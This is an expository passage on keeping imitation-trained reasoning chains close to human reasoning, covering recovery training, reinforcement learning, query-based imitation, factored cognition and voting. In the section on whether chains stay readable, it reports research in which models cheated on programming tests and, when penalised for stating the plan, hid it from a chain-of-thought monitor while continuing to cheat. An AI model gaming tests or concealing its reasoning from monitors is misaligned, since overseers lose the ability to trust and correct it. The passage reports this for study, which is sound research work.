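Errors that researchers invent may differ from the ones a model makes. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a system that searches for documents instead of writing text. To answer a question that needs several passages, the system finds one passage, adds it to the query and searches again. On questions that needed four passages, 70% of the states it reached at the third search already contained a wrong passage. It found a missing passage from 28% of these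 states, compared with 67% of states without errors. Some flawed states came from harder questions, so the researchers also deleted the wrong passages from the flawed states. The success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, which shows that the errors themselves did harm.

They then trained the system on its own flawed states. No human had to label these states, because a passage that is still missing is the right next result whatever else the system has found. Training on states with artificially added wrong passages closed about half of the gap between ordinary training and this method. Training on states the system had reached itself was hardly better if the researchers collected them only once. The rest of the gain came from collecting new states as the system changed, which is why DAgger works in rounds. A library of typical errors may therefore help an imitator at first, then become less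 useful as its mistakes change. For written reasoning, new flawed states would also need new labels.

Another design lets a model rewrite its earlier steps to remove errors. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFCOT*, borrow the idea from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. In DiffCoT, the "noise" is poor reasoning. A search program produces several versions of each step and ranks them by a reward. The highest-ranked version counts as clean, and lower-ranked versions count as increasingly noisy.

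DiffCoT trains a model on chains whose older steps are clean and whose most recent steps are noisy, and the model learns to prefer better versions of those recent steps. In use, the model repeatedly rewrites the last few steps and adds one more. If it restored "per person" to step 3 of the water budget, the later steps would continue from a state like those in human chains, whereas with the stitched method the wrong figure would stay in the text and could still influence what follows. But DiffCoT rewrites only a window of recent steps, so it can't correct an error that becomes apparent only after the step has left that window.

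DiffCoT improved most results on three mathematics tests. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 13.2%, while the best alternative reached 5.1%. But with Llama3-8B, it scored 39.3% on the easiest level, compared with 43.3% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and it also did worse on the second level. These scores don't show how much of the gain comes from rewriting and how much from training on steps ranked by a reward.

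Training on recovery demonstrations can still be almost entirely human imitation if people supply both the errors and the repairs. Drafts with their corrections, or recordings of people thinking aloud, would show how humans recover from mistakes. A faithful imitator of this material would also learn to make the errors, but training can exclude the wrong steps from the loss and keep them only as context. The training is less closely tied to human reasoning when a program invents the errors or a reward selects the repairs, as in DiffCoT.

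### Reward for the right answer

Researchers can also reward the whole chain instead of labeling individual steps. Ranzato and colleagues proposed this in 2015, in the same paper that named exposure bias. They first trained a model by teacher forcing, then let it generate the end of each text and rewarded it for the quality of the result. As training went on, the model generated more of each text, until it was generating all of it.

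In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the aim is to maximise the average reward R over chains that the imitator writes:

J = E[R(chain)], averaging over the imitator's own chains.

The imitator writes many chains, and training makes the steps in chains that received above-average reward more probable and the steps in those that received below-average reward less probable. All the states come from the imitator's own steps, so the states in training are like those in use as long as the questions are similar. A chain with an error and a successful repair receives as much reward as one with no errors, so the imitator can learn to recover even if no human text shows it how.

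*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to second attempts at a problem. Fine-tuning on records of successful corrections worked poorly, partly because the errors in the records differed from the model's own. Rewarding the model for improving on its own first attempts worked better, raising the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second by 15.6 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems.

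The reasoning models of 2025 used this approach on a much larger scale. To make R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), DeepSeek started with a model trained on ordinary text and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, without first training it on examples of long reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from about 16% to 71%, its chains grew longer, and it began to re-examine its earlier steps.

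Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that reward can specifically teach recovery. They gave the two teachers the openings of student solutions and rewarded them for reaching the right answer from there. After this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy at finishing half-written solutions rose from 28.9% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on problems it solved from the beginning fell by 6.6 points, so the gain didn't come from a general improvement at mathematics. Students that learned from the retrained teachers also did better, by 0.8 to 3.8 points on average. Zhang and colleagues note that the reward lets a teacher abandon the student's line of reasoning.

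That freedom also weakens the imitation of humans. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing in the training makes the imitator favour the steps a person would write. A chain that reaches 120,000 litres by sound reasoning gets the same reward as one that gets there through two errors that cancel out.

Developers can restore some of the connection by penalising departures from a model that writes more like people. Agarwal and colleagues combine the two aims in one objective,

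(1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the teacher,

where α sets the balance. Suppose the divergence is KL(student‖teacher) over whole chains, the teacher is a good imitator of people, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best possible student then writes each chain with a probability proportional to

teacher's probability × exp[reward × (1 − α)/α].

The probability of every chain with a right answer rises by the same factor relative to chains with wrong answers. With α = ⅓, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If the teacher is right 20% of the time, the student is right 65% of the time, and each kind of reasoning is as common among the student's right chains as among the teacher's. Even as α approaches zero, the student only discards the wrong chains, and its divergence from the teacher is at most log 5, or about 1.6, regardless of the chains' length.

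In principle, then, training with a reward need not move the student far from human reasoning. In practice, training only approximates this ideal student. If developers leave out the penalty, any student that always answers correctly scores equally well, including one whose steps no person would write. The formula also preserves the flaws in the teacher's chains that reached the right answer by luck.

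Rewarding success doesn't always remove bad habits. Lauffer and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter student on its own chains, keeping only those that had passed all the tests, and its performance fell severely. In some of these chains the agent read files over and over in long loops, but the problems were easy enough that it solved them anyway. Removing the most repetitive chains with a simple filter did not prevent the decline. The result shows that passing a test is a poor check on the individual steps. It doesn't show that reasoning models have the same problem, because they are trained with full reinforcement learning and this student was only fine-tuned on successful chains.

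The method also needs a way to score the result, and none exists for an unprecedented decision such as how to supply the first settlement on Mars. An imitator could learn to recover on problems with known answers and then apply that skill to the settlement, but the reward gives no reason to expect that people would still endorse its steps.

### Whether people can still read the chains

If the reward no longer ties each step to human writing, the chains could gradually turn into a private notation. R1-Zero moved some way in this direction. DeepSeek reported that the model's chains were hard to read and mixed languages. For the later model R1, the company first fine-tuned on a small set of readable examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which suggests that the most effective chains were not quite the most readable.

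There is also good evidence that people and other models can follow much of what reasoning models write. Sinha and colleagues could follow the reasoning of thinking models in their running-sum task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to read the chains of a stronger one working on programming tasks. The weaker model caught far more attempts to cheat the tests when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. The reasoning often stated the plan to cheat in plain English.

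A chain can be readable even if a person wouldn't have written it. It might spell out a plan to cheat, which few people would do, or be clear at every step but take a route that no human would choose. It may also leave out some of what determined the answer.

Rewarding chains for looking acceptable can make this worse. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it cheated less at first, but with more training it learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

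## Asking for help or starting afresh before a chain becomes unfamiliar

An imitator will still make mistakes when people use it, however well developers train it to recover from them. As a further safeguard, it can ask a person before taking a doubtful step. It can also avoid long chains by splitting a problem into small questions or comparing several separate attempts.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

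In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), an imitator starts with many candidate models of the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability for every possible next step in every state, and has a weight that represents how plausible the model is. Whenever the demonstrator takes a step, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the step, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's own steps don't change the weights, so it never treats its own guesses as evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

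At each step the imitator uses only the most plausible models. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. With α = 0.1 and weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, it keeps the first two models. It drops the third because 0.07 is less than 0.097, which is 0.1 times the combined weight of the first three, and it drops the fourth by the same rule.

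The imitator then gives each possible step the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the step. Suppose the next step in a water budget is to add a reserve of either a fifth or a quarter. One model gives these options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 to each. The lowest values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the imitator adds a fifth 50% of the time, adds a quarter 30% of the time, and asks the other 20%.

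If both models gave 0.5 to each option, the imitator would never ask for help, because it asks only when the models give different probabilities. People vary in how much reserve they allow, and an imitator that has learned the proportions can reproduce that variation without help.

The rule also makes slips rarer. Suppose one plausible model leaves out "per person" with probability 1 in 1,000, as people do, and another does so with probability 1 in 100. The imitator then makes the slip by itself in only 0.1% of attempts and asks for help in another 0.9%. If behaviour cloning had learned the second model, its imitator would make the slip ten times as often.

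### What the theorems guarantee

Let θ be the probability that the imitator asks for help at a given step. As long as the imitator keeps the model that matches the demonstrator, it never takes a step when acting alone with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking adds θ times the demonstrator's probability, so each step is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. In the reserve example, if the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the budget has a reserve of a quarter with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times 0.3.

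These factors multiply along a chain. If the values of θ add up to at most 2 in every chain, the imitator is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the demonstrator to produce any given chain. An act that the demonstrator performs in one chain in a million would then occur in at most 7.4 in a million. Behaviour cloning gives no such bound after a first mistake.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never drops the true model, where w is the true model's starting weight. The true model can drop out only if other models, by luck, predict the demonstrator's steps much better. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%.

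They also prove that queries become rare. If |A| is the number of possible steps, the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most

S = |A|(24/w + 12)/α³.

Since this sum is finite, θ can't keep returning to any fixed level forever. The imitator may never stop asking for help, but it asks less and less often.

Their main result concerns events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator took every step. Let p be the probability of such an event within T steps under the demonstrator, and let x be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model is among those it keeps. Their proof gives

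x × exp(−K/∛x) ≤ p, where K = ∛(T²S).

As p approaches zero, so does x. If p is zero, x is too, and the event can happen only if the true model has dropped out. An act that no person would perform therefore has a total probability of at most α/w, however long the chain. Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction relies on something close to this bound.

The inequality gives almost no protection against acts that people perform only very rarely. For a ten-step chain with two possible steps each time, a starting weight of one half, and α = 0.01, K is about 2,290, and the inequality rules nothing out unless p is below e⁻²²⁹⁰, or roughly one in 10⁹⁹⁴. The bound is this weak because the limit on queries holds only on average. The imitator might ask unusually often in the few chains where something terrible happens, so the factors of 1 + θ could be large in those chains.

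Another theorem bounds the KL divergence from the imitator's whole chains to the demonstrator's, again as long as the true model is among those kept. This divergence grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks towards zero. The bound also covers the states that the imitator reaches itself.

Most earlier theory assumes that a learner can restart the same kind of task many times. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They point out that a driving program can learn by crashing if it gets a new car each time, but not if it has only one car. The first settlement on Mars is a similar case, because it can't be restarted after a failure.

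They tried the method in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent chooses "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and question, so there are 3¹² (531,441) possible models. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the correct set. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

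The imitator was cautious even about fairly likely choices. A thousand steps into one run, the models it still kept assigned one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest. Yet it needed help with only about 4% of recommendations over the whole run, while the theorem's upper limit S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. The method can evidently do far better than its guarantee, at least in a simulation where the list of models is certain to include the right one.

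### When asking isn't enough

Nobody can draw up such a list for human reasoning. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model will never match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available model rarely causes it, but they haven't proved this.

A mismatch between the candidates and people matters most when all the candidates share it. Suppose every candidate learned from ordinary human text, and none learned how people respond to a missing "per person". After the slip in the water budget, they all continue with the recycling loss. The imitator doesn't ask for help because the candidates agree, but candidates that agree with each other can still differ from people.

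The designers also have to choose α. A smaller value keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but keeps it asking for help longer. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value well below the true model's starting weight, but they have no general advice on how the designers should estimate that weight.

The bounds on events also assume that the demonstrator responds to a chain the same way regardless of who wrote it. Someone who knows that a machine wrote the last twenty steps may check them more carefully than their own. The guarantee then no longer applies, although the extra checking may improve the chain.

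A person also has to be available at every step. If θ averages 1% over a chain of 1,000 steps, the imitator makes about ten requests. A person who has followed the chain can answer quickly, but someone new would first have to read all the earlier steps. Cohen and colleagues mention LazyDAgger, a robotics system designed to interrupt people less often. Once it requests help, it keeps doing so until its estimated error falls well below the level that triggered the first request. It makes more requests in total but groups them together. This would suit written reasoning, because someone who has just read the chain can easily supply several steps.

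Computation is another obstacle. A program can compare half a million simple models, but it can't compare all the possible settings of a large neural network. Developers can instead train a few networks and have the imitator ask for help when their predictions differ. EnsembleDAgger, a 2019 robotics method that Cohen and colleagues cite, does something similar, and its developers found that it made their imitator more robust. But networks with the same design and training text are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

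In text, networks may also disagree only about wording. Suppose two networks express the same content, but each picks at random from 20 wordings, of which only 10 are on both lists. Adding up the lower of the two probabilities for each wording gives one half, so the imitator asks for help half the time. A practical method would have to group wordings by meaning before comparing probabilities, and the grouping could go wrong. For example, treating "25 litres per day" and "25 litres per person per day" as the same step would hide the error in the water budget.

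### Small questions in fresh contexts

We can try to keep the imitator out of unfamiliar states instead of watching for them. Paul Christiano has proposed a scheme called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question by asking a machine sub-questions. The machine answers each one exactly as that person would if they had access to the same machine, so the person is in effect consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A real system would replace these perfect copies with an imitator.

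Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a setup in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies. Each copy also has 15 minutes and may have 100 assistants. With two levels of assistants, that makes up to 10,101 sessions and about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a year of full-time work, although no session lasts more than 15 minutes. Ought calls such methods factored cognition, and proposes training a model on records of these short sessions and applying it repeatedly.

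Each helper starts from a short question instead of a long history, so its own mistakes have few steps in which to build up. If a chain of T steps is split into T/k pieces of k steps, each in a fresh context, the worst-case bound is k²ε per piece and kTε in total, instead of T²ε. For 1,000 steps in pieces of ten, the bound falls by a factor of 100. Researchers can also test the imitator on many short questions with far fewer resources than on long chains.

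But the calculation assumes that a wrong answer to one question does no harm elsewhere. Suppose the settlement loses 5 litres of water per person per day, but the imitator in charge of the water budget leaves out "per person" and asks a helper, "How much water does the settlement lose in 500 days if it loses 5 litres a day?" The helper is in a familiar state, because people answer such questions all the time, and it correctly answers 2,500 litres. It can't see that "per person" is missing or that there are 40 settlers. Even a perfect expert in its place would give the same answer, whereas an expert who saw the whole chain could have spotted the mistake. So a fresh context can make each step more like a human's while making an error harder to correct.

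Helpers also pass errors back up to the imitator. If one helper reports that the next supply ship will arrive in 50 days when the correct figure is 500, the imitator will pass the wrong figure to other helpers as a fact. If each helper is wrong 1% of the time, a group of ten will give at least one wrong answer in nearly 10% of cases, and a group of 10,101 will give about 100 wrong answers on average.

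Someone must also combine the answers, and the state they do this from may itself be long and unfamiliar. Some tasks also don't divide neatly. A translator uses a whole sentence to decide what each word means, so helpers who see only a word or two will translate badly. The question of how much risk a first crew may accept for the sake of later crews might break down into ordinary questions about accidents and costs, but whoever combines the answers still has to answer the original question.

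*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* tested language models from before 2025 on answering sub-questions in separate, fresh contexts. Their written reasoning reflected what determined their answers much more accurately than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. They kept only some of the performance gain from step-by-step reasoning, so isolating the sub-questions seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat. The experiment did not test whether the answers were closer to those a person would give.

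### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) measured how much worse people judge an argument when each sees only part of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one sub-claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim was accepted only if every step passed.

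The 49 arguments averaged about four steps each. With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. But the researchers chose these settings after seeing the results, and performance depended heavily on the settings. With another reasonable choice, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

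Many errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations described them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could fit teenagers. Other parts of the review showed that they were adults (one was a college graduate), but these clues were scattered and hard to condense into a short quotation. In eight of the nine wrongly accepted arguments that the researchers examined, judges overlooked that evidence for part of a claim was missing, which they could have checked if they had read the whole review.

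This test was harder than one with accidental mistakes would be, because experts had deliberately argued for false claims. The judges also couldn't ask anyone for more information, as a person in HCH could. But requiring every step to pass would also reject many honest arguments. If judges accept each sound step 81% of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes 43% of the time, and one with twenty steps passes less than 2% of the time.

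### Taking a vote

A scheme with thousands of helpers needs some way to tolerate errors. The usual method in computing is to do each calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and wrong answers always match, the majority is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.0003. In a chain of 1,000 steps, one attempt per step would produce ten errors on average. A vote at every step reduces the average to 0.3, and the chain is free of errors about 74% of the time. With five attempts per step, this rises to 99%. The model that computed an MD5 fingerprint relied on votes of this kind.

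Majority votes work less well when a question has many good answers. Three sound water budgets, for example, may differ in every line. In reliability amplification, Christiano's proposal for this problem, three copies of an imitator discuss the question and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

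With an error rate of 0.01, exactly one of the three copies is wrong about 2.9% of the time. If the vote were no better than a random pick, the wrong proposal would win a third of those cases, and the error rate would stay at 0.01. If the two correct copies can usually identify the wrong proposal, so that it wins only a tenth of those cases, the error rate falls to about 0.003. The gain depends on how well the copies can judge each other's work, and judging may be harder than solving the problem.

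Copies that vote on each step also have to preserve any plan behind it. One copy may propose a large reserve because it intends to cut the number of supply ships later. If the others approve the reserve without knowing the plan, they can't carry it out if that copy fails. Christiano answers that the copies would have to agree on a shared plan that any of them can continue. In written reasoning, this means putting the plan in the text.

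All these calculations assume that the copies fail independently, but copies that read the same flawed chain are likely to fail together. If three of them vote on step 6 of the water budget, they all read "2,500 litres" above it and are likely to continue from that figure. Suppose the imitator is always wrong in 0.5% of states and wrong 0.5% of the time in the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1%, as before, but a vote of three lowers it only to about 0.51%, and more votes can't bring it below 0.5%. Voting can make things worse in states where the imitator is wrong more often than right. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

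The copies could instead answer the original question separately and compare their decisions. Then a slip in one chain can't affect the others. If each chain is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. But the chains share a question and a training history, so they may misjudge a strange question in the same way. Long chains can also be wrong more than half the time, and then a majority vote would be wrong even more often.

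Voting also changes what the imitator imitates. If 60% of people would choose one decision and 40% another, a majority of three independent copies chooses the first 65% of the time, and a majority of many more copies almost always does. This is probably welcome for a water budget, but on a question that divides people, it replaces the range of human answers with the most common one.

### Recognising an unfamiliar state

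An imitator that could detect when its state had become unfamiliar could then ask for help or start again. Low probability under the model is one possible sign, but sound text is often improbable too. And after a slip such as leaving out "per person", later steps become probable again, so a monitor that checked only the latest steps would soon find nothing unusual.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty can reveal drift. Uncertainty rose in the 2025 measurements of entropy calibration, which suggests that it contains some information about drift, but an average over many samples doesn't show which chain has gone wrong. A model can also become more confident as it goes astray, as the sudoku model of Helbling and colleagues did. The method of monitoring and backtracking uses a stronger model's probabilities, but even these can fail to reveal an error of a word or two.

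Disagreement between attempts has a similar weakness as a warning sign when the attempts share a history. Nam and colleagues found that models tend to repeat a wrong answer planted in their history, so several copies with such a history would often agree on the same mistake. A monitor that checks for disagreement would then miss it.

None of these experiments directly measured how well a warning sign separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose the imitator needs help at 10 steps in a chain of 1,000, and the detector flags 80% of those steps and 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 8 steps and wrongly flag about 50.

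An imitator that notices an error should probably remove the flawed steps, not just write a warning beneath them, because Cheng and colleagues found that a failed attempt can go on doing harm even after the model has recognised it as a failure. Removing steps also removes whatever was right in them, so someone has to decide what to keep.

Comparing separate attempts avoids some of these difficulties. If one water budget comes to 3,000 litres and two others, written from scratch, come to 120,000, something is wrong, even if each step looks ordinary. The imitator can then ask a helper who has seen none of the budgets whether 40 people could live for 500 days on 3,000 litres with 80% recycling. This short question includes the number of people, which the faulty steps had ignored. But if all three budgets took the date of the next supply ship from the same wrong schedule, they would agree, and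 the helper would have no reason to object.
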